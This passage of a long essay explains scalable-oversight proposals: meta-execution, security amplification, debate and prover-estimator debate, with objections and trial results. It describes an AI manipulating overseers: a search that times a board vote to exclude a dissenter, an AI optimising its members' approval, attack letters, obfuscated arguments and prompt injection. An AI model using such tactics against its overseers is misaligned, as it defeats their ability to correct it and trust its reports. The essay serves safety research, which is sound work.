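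Although the definition is endlessly recursive, Arthur can be trained in an ordinary way. He occasionally asks Hugh for a rating, and Hugh's answers train a model that predicts the ratings Hugh isn't asked for. At first Arthur is little help to Hugh. As Arthur improves, he helps Hugh give better-informed ratings, and learning from those improves Arthur further, until he reaches the limits of the technology.

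Christiano's better-known version of this idea is iterated amplification. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises it as training an AI to answer a hard question from the combined answers to easier ones. A group of copies of the AI works out an answer slowly, a new model learns to give the same answer quickly, and copies of the new model form the next group. Without that learning step, the amount of work would multiply in every round.

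This assumes that somebody who thinks for a long time, with help, can oversee an agent slightly smarter than himself, and that nothing damages Hugh's judgement along the way. If a bad argument corrupts Hugh's judgement in the first round, Arthur learns the corrupted judgement and repeats it to Hugh as advice in the second.

### Why splitting might remove attacks

An attack is an input that makes a normally cooperative overseer stop cooperating. It might be blackmail, a misleading philosophical argument, or a phrase that happens to provoke the overseer. Adding copies of the overseer doesn't protect against attacks, because an argument that persuades one copy to sabotage the work will persuade the others. Extra copies do help against rare, random lapses, and Christiano calls this use of them reliability amplification. Security amplification means combining the copies into a group that is harder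 to attack than any one of them.

Christiano's argument uses a measure of how complex a query is. He writes kᴬ for the complexity of the simplest attack on one copy, and k⁰ for the complexity of the questions that are too simple to split any further. He then needs three premises:

1. The group can split every query more complex than k⁰ into strictly simpler ones.
2. kᴬ is greater than k⁰, so no question at the bottom is complex enough to be an attack.
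3. If every copy behaves cooperatively, so does the group.

When someone sends the group a query that would corrupt a single copy, no copy reads all of it. The copies split it until every piece is simpler than kᴬ, and therefore safe. An attack that works on the group must be more complex than one that works on a single copy. If Christiano then builds a group out of groups, the simplest attack becomes more complex again, and after enough rounds nobody could find one. The argument is valid if the premises hold, but harmless steps can add up to something harmful, so the group's cooperation needs a separate defence.

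To define complexity, Christiano imagines asking a well-meaning person to choose a query at random. She can do this in any way that isn't actively evil. She might type random letters, ask about something in her own life, or work down through a hierarchy of topics, tossing a coin at each branch. Let μ(Q) be the probability that she ends up with the query Q. Its complexity is

k(Q) = −log μ(Q).

Base-2 logarithms give complexity in bits, so a query that she would choose one time in 1,024 has a complexity of 10 bits. Strange queries are complex because she would rarely think of them. Short queries can't be very complex, since she might type them by accident.

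Half the time she uses one particular method. She chooses a random query, imagines answering it, and picks one of the subqueries that come up. This is what makes the mathematics work. Suppose the subquery Q′ could come up under any of the parent queries Q₁, Q₂ and so on, and that each parent has N subqueries. She uses this method with probability ½, chooses the parent Qᵢ with probability μ(Qᵢ), and then picks Q′ with probability 1/N. Adding up all the parents gives

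μ(Q′) ≥ Σ μ(Qᵢ) / 2N.

Let Q be the parent the system is actually working on. The subquery Q′ is simpler than Q if μ(Q′) is greater than μ(Q), and the formula guarantees this as long as Q has less than 1/(2N) of the total probability of all the parents. In other words, someone who sees only the subquery must have less than a 1/(2N) chance of guessing its parent. If N is 16, that chance is 1/32, or 2⁻⁵, so each subquery must discard about 5 bits of information about its parent.

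For example, if Q′ has 1,000 equally likely parents, it is at least 31 times as probable as any of them, which makes it about 5 bits simpler. With only 20 equally likely parents, the formula guarantees nothing. "Is 35 greater than 30?" passes easily because it could come from a question about exam marks or the weather. But anyone who reads the board's question about the promised ambulance can roughly guess the larger question. So the four questions the AI asked the board earlier are small enough for a busy person but much too revealing for Christiano's scheme.

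The condition is stricter than necessary, because the person might also think of Q′ directly. Christiano was sure that his definition wasn't the right one and hoped someone would improve it. He suspected that the network linking questions to their subquestions would have to be a small set expander, which roughly means that no small group of questions links mostly to its own members.

### What a hundred million harmless questions would prove

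Christiano thought researchers could test the premise that the bottom questions are too simple to be attacks, which is a claim about people. Somebody who writes a query every 30 seconds for 40 hours a week produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people produce about 2 million. He guessed that people trying to find attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as people writing queries at random, so a year's work by the ten would be equivalent to between 20 million and 2 billion random queries.

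He concluded that it would be easy to check whether 100 million (10⁸) random queries contain an attack on a careful overseer who has heard about the dangers, and he would be surprised if they did. He felt "pretty safe" relying on 10⁸ queries (about 27 bits) to contain no attack and "pretty unsafe" about 10³⁰ (about 100 bits), but he didn't know where in between the attacks would begin.

Suppose researchers test 10⁸ random queries and find no attack. They can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 3 in every 10⁸ random queries are attacks. But they can't conclude that every query of 27 bits or less is safe, because a particular query with a probability of one in 10⁸ has a 37 percent chance of never coming up in the test. Testing about 300 million queries would raise the chance of seeing it to 95 percent.

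Deliberate selection is a much bigger problem. The private ambulance firm's AI might try a trillion versions of a letter on an imitation of the board and send the one that works best, which amounts to about 40 bits of selection. The test would almost certainly miss an attack that comes up once in a trillion random queries, but the firm is looking for such attacks.

So a clean test would protect the board only if splitting removes the effects of the firm's search. Christiano thought it might, because what a copy sees depends on both the letter and the other copies, who choose how to divide the letter and try to avoid creating anything dangerous. The firm has to defeat their efforts as well. This hope is reasonable, but the sample of harmless queries is no evidence for it, because those queries came from somebody who wasn't trying to deceive anyone.

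A strictly enforced list would be better protection. If a copy can open only inputs on the list, and researchers have tried every one, the firm won't find a bad entry however long it searches. At Christiano's rate of 200,000 a year, trying 10⁸ inputs would take about 500 person-years, which would be expensive but possible. Trying 10³⁰ would be impossible. The researchers would also have to recognise corrupted answers. And because an attack can be a series of messages, the list would have to cover everything a copy sees in its short life.

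Experience with language models also suggests that random tests are too easy. In a prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in text that an AI will read. According to *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025), detectors and specially trained models often do well on fixed tests but fail against attackers who adapt to the defence. Other defences, which resemble meta-execution, use a quarantined model to read the suspect text and a privileged model to choose the actions. No data passes from the first to the second, so the hidden instructions can't change the privileged model's task. Meta-execution can't offer this guarantee, because the copies that decide receive answers about the text.

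### A phrase, an argument and an intuition

Christiano tested the idea on three imaginary weaknesses. In one, a copy goes badly wrong whenever it sees or thinks of the phrase "not playing solitaire". Under meta-execution, one copy can see "not", another "playing" and another "solitaire", while other copies assemble the meaning from pointers, so no copy needs to see the whole phrase. A copy might still write it by chance, so the copies should vary their wording at random. The attacker then has to create a situation in which some copy is likely to write the phrase anyway, which looks much harder than putting it in a letter. Nothing helps if the dangerous phrase is as common as "one more", but an overseer that fragile would be unsafe to start with.

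A persuasive but wrong argument is harder to handle, because somebody has to judge it. Christiano suggests that a copy ask "Does #1 follow from #2 and #3?" and then look at the record of how the group reached its verdict. If the record is convincing but the argument is wrong, perhaps one step contains a trick, and the copies can split that step further, or perhaps the record itself is misleading. He admits that an argument might stay convincing at every level of inspection and still be wrong, in which case no number of rounds would remove it.

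He couldn't think of a plausible example, and he wasn't sure that such an argument should count as an attack, since the overseer would seem to be convinced for reasons the overseer endorses. This seems too generous, because endorsement requires undistorted thought, and the overseer's judgement is distorted if it has the same blind spot at every level, however often the overseer rechecks it.

The last weakness is bad intuition. People answer some questions in twenty seconds and can't explain how. A board member might recoil when asked whether a death in the hills should count the same as a death in the city, because the question sounds cold. The AI could ask many variants of the question, look for reasons to distrust this kind of reaction, and treat her answer as one piece of evidence among several. These precautions would be worth taking even without the rest of the scheme.

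### Skills that exist only as a whole

Christiano credits Wei Dai with an example that shows the drawback of this approach. Someone has learned to translate English into French by seeing many phrases with their translations, but she doesn't know how she does it. If the system shows each copy of her only part of a sentence, the translation gets worse. After enough rounds, no copy knows any French, and the group can only recommend a dictionary.

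Dai could see only one way for such a group to match a modern translation program. The copies would have to reproduce the program's calculations step by step, each acting as a "human transistor" that ignores what the words mean. Christiano thought they could do better by first working out the text's meaning and then expressing it in the other language. For instance, one copy could ask whether a phrase is an idiom, and another could look up sentences that use it.

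Dai asked to see this done with an ambiguous sentence about undisciplined children who couldn't sit still. In the sketch he received, the copies try every way of splitting the sentence in two. For each split, some copies list the possible meanings of the two halves, and others judge how plausible each combination is. This finds the obvious reading, but to find the other one, the copies would have to go much deeper, perhaps by searching a large collection of texts. The complete procedure is exponentially slow.

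Dai also pointed out that an AI would have to learn linguistics before it could translate this way, although existing programs learn to translate without it. An AI that has to use this harder method may fall behind one that doesn't. Christiano agreed that this is a general restriction on iterated amplification.

Some tasks look more promising. Christiano played three rounds of a game in which two debaters argue about what a picture shows. One says it's a cat because it has pointed ears. If the other disagrees, the first must support this with a simpler claim, such as that two lines meet at 60 degrees, and so on until they disagree about a single pixel, which the judge is allowed to look at. He thought the honest debater could win quite easily, so recognising a cat may well split into tiny questions even though people do it at a glance. Three rounds are very little evidence, but they do show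 that a skill can feel indivisible to the person who has it and still have a workable substitute.

Dai's more serious point is that cooperation may be like translation. An overseer who wants to be helpful has to understand what people mean, what they care about, and when to leave a decision to them, and she can't explain how she does any of it. Suppose the chair of the hospital board writes, "Let's look at this again in the spring." Everyone on the board knows this means no. A copy that sees one phrase at a time will record a promise to reconsider, and won't realise it has missed anything. So splitting a decision to protect the copies from attack may also stop them from using much of the understanding that made them worth consulting.

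### Can small pieces reason about anything?

Christiano would keep splitting anyway. He accepts that this would leave him with an overseer who can answer only the billion most common queries, which he calls an impoverished overseer. He then asks whether enough copies of this overseer, working together, could still become arbitrarily smart. If they could, he calls the overseer universal.

An overseer with a finite list of inputs could write down an answer to each, and the AI could use that lookup table instead of the overseer. A computer's processor is also little more than a fixed set of responses to simple inputs, and with enough time and memory it can run any program. So copies of the overseer that can only compare two digits could, in principle, carry out any calculation. But somebody has to write a processor's programs, whereas in meta-execution the copies have to invent the program themselves,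 and it has to serve what the overseer cares about.

Dai asked why such a scheme needs a person at all if an algorithm could do the same simple steps. One reply was that a person who sees only small inputs can still contribute far more than anything a programmer could write by hand. For example, she knows what "ambulance" means. It is an open question whether a billion such pieces of knowledge are enough.

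Christiano tried to make the question more exact in *Towards formalizing universality*. A system that answers questions is "ascription universal" if it is better informed than any particular simpler computation. Suppose a neural network has learned from thousands of closures that some towns do badly, and nobody knows what patterns it has detected. A universal group of copies would have to know everything the network has learned. If the network were computing a plan to trick the group, we wouldn't expect the plan to succeed. This standard is very demanding, and the translation example suggests that a group could fall short of it because the network has learned something that no series of small questions brings out.

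Some critics doubt that the copies could come close to it. One chose Hessian-free optimisation, a mathematical technique for training neural networks, as an example of something with no simple everyday metaphor. He couldn't see how a succession of agents who can each learn algebra in a day could together design machines with it. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Eliezer Yudkowsky recalls that Christiano described people who each live for one day and pass around one another's phone numbers, with nobody aware of the whole. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after the philosopher John Searle's story of a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules he doesn't understand.

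Christiano's answer to the loss of particular skills is that the group can use what other people know. A group with no French can hire a translator. It needs a good policy for deciding whom to ask and what to believe, and all outside information brings some risk. As Christiano says, this separates the problem from the training of the AI, but Dai objects that his original dilemma returns when the group decides how large a question to ask the translator.

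Christiano hoped that researchers would eventually find a small set of questions and answers from which all other reasoning follows. He thought that if amplification worked well, there was about a 50 percent chance that it would use a set of this kind that people understand, and about a 50 percent chance that it would use a messier one learned from people.

### Mistakes in the splitting itself

The hospital example contains a mistake. The first copy asked what increase in journey time the research links with more deaths, and the reply was 30 minutes. But the American study also found a weaker effect between 10 and 30 minutes. When one copy compared 12 with 30 and said no, 27,000 people were left out of the calculation. That copy's arithmetic was right and nobody had attacked it. The mistake came from the first question, which allowed only one number, and anybody who had read the whole study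 could have noticed the problem.

Dai worried about this kind of flaw. He compared splitting a task to writing a program, and programs have bugs. An attacker who knows about a bug can exploit it without corrupting any copy. If the ambulance firm knew that the copies record one figure per study, it could send a study whose most prominent figure suits the firm. Christiano had already conceded a related limit, which is that security amplification removes only the weaknesses that came from the human, so any that the AI picks up in training remain.

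Bugs are also hard to fix. When customers complain about a bad translation, the developers of an ordinary program can use the complaint as training data, and training adjusts the relevant internal settings. A tree of a million small answers has no obvious equivalent. One participant in the discussion suggested working down the tree from the corrected final answer, asking at each step how the answers below would have to change. He also suggested running several versions of a query with different methods, so that a mistake in one might not appear in the others.

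Dai replied that different versions won't help if every copy shares a mistaken idea, for example because the whole field of linguistics is wrong about something. He was also unconvinced by the search down the tree. A programmer debugging a translator checks whether the intermediate results sound sensible, which takes a feeling for language, and the splitting removed that feeling from the copies. This objection is strong, and it applies equally to a board member's feeling for what her colleagues mean.

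### What later researchers kept

Christiano later added a note to his proposal saying that he still found the basic approach plausible, but that it had become clear to him that meta-execution can't work on its own. Some years later, a forum user searched for both meta-execution and security amplification and found one passing reference in three years. Another user said the plan sounded like building a bureaucracy out of well-behaved agents, and that the bureaucracy might not behave well.

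The same mechanism has since been used for a different purpose, handling long prompts. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) stores a long prompt as a variable in a programming environment and lets a language model write code that calls the model again on pieces of it. In the version that *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies, the model working on a subproblem sees only the text for that subproblem and returns only the answer, which closely resembles meta-execution. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that a small model, GPT-5-mini, did better with this method on difficult tests with long inputs than the larger GPT-5 did without it, and at a lower cost per query.

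So splitting can make an AI more capable even when no single call sees the whole input. This is some evidence that such a process can do useful work, but almost none that it is secure. Christiano's safe limit was nearer ten words, while the guide's sample code allows up to 8,000 tokens in a piece, or roughly 6,000 English words, which leaves plenty of room for a misleading argument.

Researchers who work on human oversight still split decisions into smaller questions, but they have mostly stopped keeping the inputs tiny. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes protocols that treat a task as a computation with occasional questions to a person, and that need only a few of her judgements to catch a false claim. The protocols define her judgements as correct, so they can't detect that somebody has corrupted her. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) similarly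 criticises the whole family of methods because they all ultimately rely on a human "whose judgement can fail".

Small questions can also remain hard. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how relevant one experiment is to whether a new AI is secretly working against its developers. Experts may disagree about that, and a wrong answer can undermine the entire safety case. For the board, an equally hard question is how far an American study of heart attack patients applies to the hill villages. The paper's standard for useful splitting is that people must find each part easier to judge correctly than the whole. This is much easier to meet than Christiano's standard, because answers only need to improve and attacks don't have to be impossible.

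For tasks that don't split well, *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) divides the work by expertise. Each expert gives a weaker kind of label, which rules out a wrong answer without identifying the right one. A heart specialist could reject a closure plan that leaves the hill villages too far from treatment even if she knows nothing about nurses' contracts. But she would have to read much of the plan to do so, and it could mislead her.

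## Whether approved parts make an endorsed whole

Suppose the hospital's AI has put twenty small questions about the closure to copies that answer as the board would, and somebody has approved every answer. The AI builds a plan from the answers and treats it as approved too. But nobody has judged the plan as a whole, because the decision was split up precisely because nobody could safely judge it whole.

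The AI relies on the premise that approving each step amounts to approving the result. Christiano attaches the condition that the overseer be coherent, meaning that her judgements of the parts and of the whole fit together, so that she won't approve twenty answers and then reject the plan that follows from them. Even a careful person can fail to meet this condition simply by being uncertain, and a group of careful people can fail by voting.

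### Twenty answers that are each probably right

Suppose each answer has a 97 percent chance of being the one the board would endorse, the mistakes are independent, and the plan is sound only if all twenty answers are right. The chance that the plan is sound is then 0.97²⁰, or about 54 percent, so a board member who is 97 percent sure of each answer should be only 54 percent sure of the plan. She can consistently approve all twenty answers and still reject the plan, so her approvals are a poor guide to what she thinks of the whole plan.

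The obvious remedy is to ask more than once. This is reliability amplification, which turns an agent that fails with some small probability ε into a group of similar ability that fails much less often. If the AI puts each question to three copies and takes the majority answer, it goes wrong only when at least two of them do, which has a probability of

3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³.

With ε at 3 percent, this is about 0.26 percent, and the chance that all twenty answers are right rises to about 95 percent.

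But the copies' mistakes have to be independent. If a third of each copy's mistakes are shared by all three, because they misunderstand the question in the same way, voting raises the 54 percent only to 80 percent, and adding more copies could not raise it above 82 percent. Copies of one person, or of one AI, probably share many of their mistakes.

Voting is also harder when a question has many acceptable answers. In Christiano's version, three agents talk, each proposes an action, and the group picks at random among the proposals that most of them approve. The group fails if two agents are bad, but the probability of that is only about 3ε². The probability of one bad agent is about 3ε, and if the group then chose blindly, it would pick the bad proposal a third of the time, bringing the failure rate back to ε. So the method helps only if good agents can recognise good proposals better than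 chance, and a bad agent much cleverer than the others could still sway the choice. With long plans, three good agents may have three different plans in mind, and once the group takes one agent's first step, it depends on that agent for the rest unless they have agreed on a plan that any of them could continue.

Splitting a task adds errors and voting removes them, so the result depends on how reliable the copies were to begin with. Suppose a task has twenty parts, each decided by a majority vote of three copies. If each copy has a 3 percent error rate, the task fails 5.2 percent of the time, more often than a single copy fails on a single question. If three such groups then vote on each of the twenty parts of a larger task, that task fails about 14 percent of the time. Starting from 1 percent, the same two rounds bring the failure rate down to 0.6 percent and then 0.2 percent. Repeating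 the process reduces failures only if the initial error rate is below about 1.7 percent. Christiano thought it quite plausible, but by no means certain, that some way of splitting tasks would lose less reliability than voting restores.

### A board that accepts the reasons and rejects the conclusion

Groups can be incoherent even when no member has made a mistake. Suppose three board members in a working group agree that closing the department is right only if patients across the region would do better overall and the hill villages would still be safe enough.

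| | Better for the region? | Villages safe enough? | Close? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second member | Yes | No | No |
| Third member | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's views are consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two reasons for closing the department, and a majority also rejects closing it. An AI will therefore close the department if it asks about the reasons and infers the decision from the majority's answers, but keep it open if it asks about closure directly.

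In 2002, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that this problem, the discursive dilemma, extends beyond majority voting. Suppose a rule has to work for any consistent set of individual opinions, count all members equally, and settle every question in the same way, using only the members' answers to that question. No such rule can guarantee the group complete and consistent answers when the questions are connected as they are here.

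The full board of seven could avoid the contradiction by requiring five votes for any judgement. If five members accept each reason, at most two reject the first and at most two reject the second, so at most four can reject closure, one short of the required five. But under this rule the board will often reach no judgement at all. The rule also fails when there are more reasons. With six reasons, even requiring six votes isn't enough, because six members could each reject a different reason. Every reason would then have six votes, and so would the rejection of closure.

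An AI that chooses the questions can therefore decide the outcome by choosing whether to ask about reasons or conclusions. Members can also influence the outcome. If the second member knows that the AI will work from the reasons, she can block the closure by falsely denying that it would help the region. The dilemma can also arise with copies of a single overseer if they answer the same question differently, because taking the majority of three on each question is the procedure that fails here.

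Neither outcome is clearly what the group endorses. The best the AI can do is probably to show the members the table and ask them to think again. This requires someone to look at the whole decision, but a twelve-entry table is much safer to read than a sixty-page plan.

### Harmless questions that build an optimiser

In an example of Christiano's, one copy is asked "What does the user want?" and replies with a description of the user's values. Another is given that description and asked "What behavior is best according to those values?" Each question is harmless on its own, and the copies may answer both without error or disagreement. Together, however, they make a goal-directed agent, the design that approval-direction was meant to avoid.

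At the hospital, the first copy might reply that the board wants as few avoidable deaths in the region as its budget allows. The second copy searches for the plan that best satisfies this description. It finds one that schedules the vote for a week when the member from the hill villages is away, because she would probably ask for a delay. The board would be furious, but the description left out the board's wish to be treated honestly, and no copy had to say whether it approved of the timing.

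Christiano concluded that even if every copy is sensible, somebody has to understand which kinds of question set off this sort of search and keep the group from asking them. He thought a sufficiently paranoid person might manage this today, but he mainly hoped for progress in the theory. He also worried about answers that spread through the group because other copies keep reusing them. Some of these patterns might come to behave like agents with their own aims. He expected that reliability and security amplification, applied to whole groups, could probably deal with that, but he said he lacked the tools to analyse it.

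### Yudkowsky's objections and Christiano's replies

In his 2018 critique, Yudkowsky turned this into a general objection. In his example, thousands of good people work the parts of a computer by hand. Their goodness has no effect on what the program does, and letting them break the rules when their conscience objects wouldn't help, because none of them understands the program well enough to know when to object. People's good intentions apply to what they understand, so if a group understands something its members don't, it can't inherit their intentions about it. He allowed that some narrower premise might be true, but he didn't know which one Christiano was using.

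Christiano replied that he had never argued that a system with aligned parts must be aligned. In his view, systems go wrong when something inside them optimises for the wrong thing. So he wanted to start with weak agents that don't do this, combine them in ways that add ability without adding harmful optimisation, and repeat. This premise is clearer, but the plan now depends on recognising harmful optimisation, which the pair of innocent questions suggests is difficult. Yudkowsky gave a worse case, in which a group too clever for its members searches for whatever makes them report the highest approval, and he expected it to manipulate them. Christiano agreed that this would put them "back to square one".

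Another objection was that nothing outside the group keeps it on course as it grows. AlphaGo can learn from its own search because the rules of Go define winning, which gives every round of training an outside check. Yudkowsky imagined a network that plays better the longer it runs, and a second network that learns to jump straight to the state the first would reach after 100 steps. Repeating this needn't keep improving the player, because nothing in the procedure refers to winning. An overseer's judgement has the same problem, since it can only be tested by more of her judgement. Christiano accepted that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as she likes, but he believed that people who did so would eventually reach good enough answers.

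Yudkowsky's third doubt was about the copies. He found imitation exciting, because a perfect copy of a trustworthy person would be exactly as trustworthy as she is. But copying someone perfectly is harder than outperforming them. Imitating the Go master Shusaku well enough to fool a scholar is harder than beating him, so an AI that could copy a person perfectly would already be dangerously capable. An imperfect copy might hide something. Checking that a program solves a Rubik's Cube is much easier than checking that it doesn't also use the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals. Christiano agreed that he couldn't rely on perfect imitation. He needed a smarter overseer that could inspect a weaker agent's reasoning, and methods for finding situations where the agent would behave badly. If either proved impossible, he said, he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed".

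The two were closer on computing power. Yudkowsky thought one version of the scheme would need about a million times as much as an unsafe rival, and Christiano replied that even ten times as much would almost certainly be too much. Yudkowsky concluded that the approach couldn't produce an aligned AI unless one already had an aligned superintelligence. Christiano thought most of the difficulties were real but also applied to rival approaches, and he wanted to use experiments to settle the disagreement about splitting tasks.

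### Letting two AIs choose what the person checks

If a person can check only a few steps, someone has to choose which ones. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two competing AIs choose them through debate. As in Christiano's game about the cat picture, one AI breaks its answer into claims and the other picks a claim to dispute. The first AI then breaks that claim into smaller ones, and the process repeats until a claim is small enough for a person to judge. If every split produces eight claims and there are five levels, the full argument has 32,768 claims at the bottom level, and the person judges one of them.

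Debate could have caught the mistake that left 27,000 people out of the hospital's calculation. An opponent that had read the American study would dispute the 30-minute figure and quote the sentence about shorter increases, which a board member could check in a minute. No copy in meta-execution had a particular reason to look for that sentence.

In theory, if the debaters have unlimited computing power, a judge of modest ability can settle much harder problems than she could alone. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) predicts that the number of queries she needs grows only logarithmically with the size of the problem, so doubling the size adds a roughly constant number of queries. It is still an open question whether debates between real language models behave this way.

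### Flaws that nobody can find

In 2020 Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* described trials in which people debated questions, many of them physics problems, before human judges. The trials exposed a serious weakness, because dishonest debaters were evasive, or made an ambiguous claim and later chose whichever meaning suited them. The researchers found rules to deal with these tactics. For ambiguity, they proposed saving a copy of the debater when it makes a claim and letting the opponent later question that copy, which doesn't know how the debate has gone since.

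Researchers studying debate found no remedy for obfuscated arguments. In such an argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong and that there must be a mistake, but neither knows where. For example, a quick test can prove that the product of two very large primes has factors other than 1 and itself, without finding them. A dishonest debater says that it has no such factors, and supports this by claiming that there are none below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of the two claims is false. To say which, she would have to narrow down the factors, and for large enough numbers nobody knows how to do that in a reasonable time.

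Barnes and Christiano also give a recipe for building such arguments in ordinary language. The dishonest debater picks a claim that would probably be true if his answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. He argues that the claim supports his answer, then repeats this with other claims. If his answer is wrong and the claims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is only about one in a thousand. So some of the claims he uses to support his answer are almost certainly false, and he doesn't need to know which ones.

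An honest argument can look the same. The researchers drew up two honest arguments, each of which had about 30 claims when less than half of the detail was filled in. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident about a final claim. Suppose the hospital's AI offers 400 steps to show that the closure will cause no deaths. Its opponent has seen many similar closures and is sure that this is wrong, but can only say that every step has a small chance of being false. If one step is false, checking 20 at random has a 5 percent chance of finding it. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for random checks to find a flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws would overturn it. They believed that many important decisions have no argument of either kind.

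### Asking for probabilities instead of a flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) no longer requires the opponent to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, still breaks its answer into claims. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each claim is to be true. The prover then chooses a claim whose estimated probability it thinks is wrong, and the debate moves to that claim. At the last step, a person judges the claim directly.

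The prover earns its reward by catching the estimator out. In each round it says whether the estimator's earlier probability p for the current claim was too low (+1), about right (0) or too high (−1). Its reward is proportional to that number multiplied by

v − p,

where v is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false, when a random draw from the estimator's new probabilities settles the smaller claims. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Suppose the estimator gave a 30 percent chance that the closure will cost no lives, and then gave the supporting claims probabilities that together imply 80 percent. A prover that had said "too low" gains 0.5 on average, before weighting. Later rounds carry more weight, so an honest prover can recover its early losses when the estimator, or finally the person, tells the truth.

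Suppose the prover hides one false claim among twenty and neither AI can tell which it is. The estimator gives each claim a 5 percent chance of being false. Whichever claim the prover chooses is probably true, so the estimator is off by only 5 percentage points and the prover earns almost nothing. If the prover hides the flaw among twenty smaller claims in the next round, the error shrinks to 0.25 percentage points.

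The honest prover needs an argument that isn't too fragile. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each supporting claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. In their example, two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is that most of them do. Here ρ is 4, however many studies there are. For a chain of twenty claims that all have to be true, ρ is 20. (An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently and had an error in its main theorem, which the version of July 2026 corrects.)

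The theorem has two halves. If the argument has d levels and is ρ-stable, and the prover can correctly answer every claim in it, then an honest prover can expect at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ against any estimator. And for any prover, honest or not, some estimator holds its average reward to at most

P(correct) / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where P(correct) is how often the prover's answers are right and η is a small allowance for error. A prover that lies more often therefore earns less. This second half doesn't need stability, so in the theory a fragile argument can make the method useless but not unsafe. The prover can lose with a true answer because the only argument it has for it is fragile.

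The guarantee is hard to use in practice. Training needs about ρᵈ debates to get a useful signal, where d is the number of levels. With eight claims per level and five levels, that is 32 debates if ρ is 2, but 32,768 if every claim is essential, which is no better than picking claims at random. The upper limit on the estimator's complexity also contains a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of claims per level, or about 17 million when q is 8. The proof shows only that a good estimator exists. The procedure for constructing it can't be run because it requires the true answers in advance.

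Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but didn't think it should change many minds about obfuscated arguments. She thought the protocol didn't solve her original examples and that arguments in which errors accumulate were still a problem. Irving agreed. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), which proposes a newer protocol, likewise describes the earlier one as working only for problems with sufficiently stable decompositions.

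It is unclear how many real decisions qualify. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, report that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth, but they point out that a judge may struggle to tell whether the evidence is independent. The board might hear three arguments that the hill villages would be safe and not notice that all three depend on the same unfunded ambulance.

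The two AIs also have to know roughly the same things. Irving said that if the prover were a much stronger model, it could probably make arguments the estimator had no defence against. Another participant in the discussion asked what would happen if people always rated gloomy claims as improbable. The prover could choose claims on which the person's answers conflict, and then penalise the estimator either for disagreeing with her or for being inconsistent. Christiano's condition applies here too, since the method needs the person's judgements to fit together. Irving accepted that a systematic bias could defeat the method.

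### What trials have shown

The earliest trials, which Ought ran around 2020, are now mostly of historical interest. Each participant saw one step of an argument about a film review, without the review or the other steps. The participants caught some of the bad arguments, but they disagreed about whether a step was valid so often that the method was unreliable even for short arguments.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) report what they call the first complete trial of prover-estimator debate with trained language models. The models argued about multiple-choice questions on long passages, and stronger models stood in for the human judge. In up to 100 rounds of training, the estimator learned from its errors every round and the prover every fifth round. Neither clearly improved. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent, and the prover's average reward stayed mostly negative.

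One transcript shows a very simple case of the composition problem. The prover's first supporting claim misrepresented the answer it was meant to support, and the next claim had little to do with the first. The judge could have been right about the final claim and learned nothing about the answer. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training can teach, and they say scale isn't the only cause. Their evidence about scale is weak, because their main model had 1 billion parameters and their largest 8 billion, both tiny by 2026 standards. They also didn't test obfuscated arguments, and they don't think their results refute the protocol.

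Simpler kinds of debate have done better. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trains models on an exchange in which one player offers a solution, another criticises it, and the first replies, with a limit of 150 words per turn. Models trained this way do less reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly). *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compares 200 debates with sessions in which the judge talks to a single AI adviser. It finds that debate helps human judges correct their judgments but does not help weaker AI models do so, which is a problem for any plan to have a weaker AI model judge in the board's place.

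Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes as models improve. Language models played four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent from deceiving or escaping it. The players were rated on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means winning about ten times as often as losing. In the debate game, two models argued for three rounds over questions from four standard datasets, 20 from each. On one dataset, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were hardly any better at winning. In a game where attackers hid flaws in 225 computer programs, greater ability helped the attackers much more than the overseers. The models date from early 2025 or before, and the debaters argued freely instead of splitting their claims into a tree.

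Engels and colleagues then modelled nested oversight, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. In their numerical examples, the whole chain succeeded less than 52 percent of the time when the final system was 400 Elo points stronger than the first overseer, and less often for larger gaps. Nobody ran such a chain. The figures come from a mathematical model that assumes every step has to succeed, so the steps' chances of success multiply, as they did for the board's twenty answers.

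Shorter steps don't solve this by themselves. Suppose an overseer has a 300-point advantage in the game against an opponent of equal general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill to either side. The formula Engels and colleagues use then gives a 36 percent chance of crossing the 400-point gap in one step. Two steps of 200 points both succeed 41 percent of the time, because each is much more likely to succeed than the single large step. With three steps the figure falls to 38 percent, because the extra step adds more risk than the shorter distances remove.

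## Choosing which questions are worth asking

Splitting a decision produces far more questions than the board can answer in an hour, so the AI has to choose among them. For each question, it needs to know how much the answer is expected to improve the decision and how much of the board's time it would take. Decision theorists call the expected improvement the value of information.

### What an answer is worth

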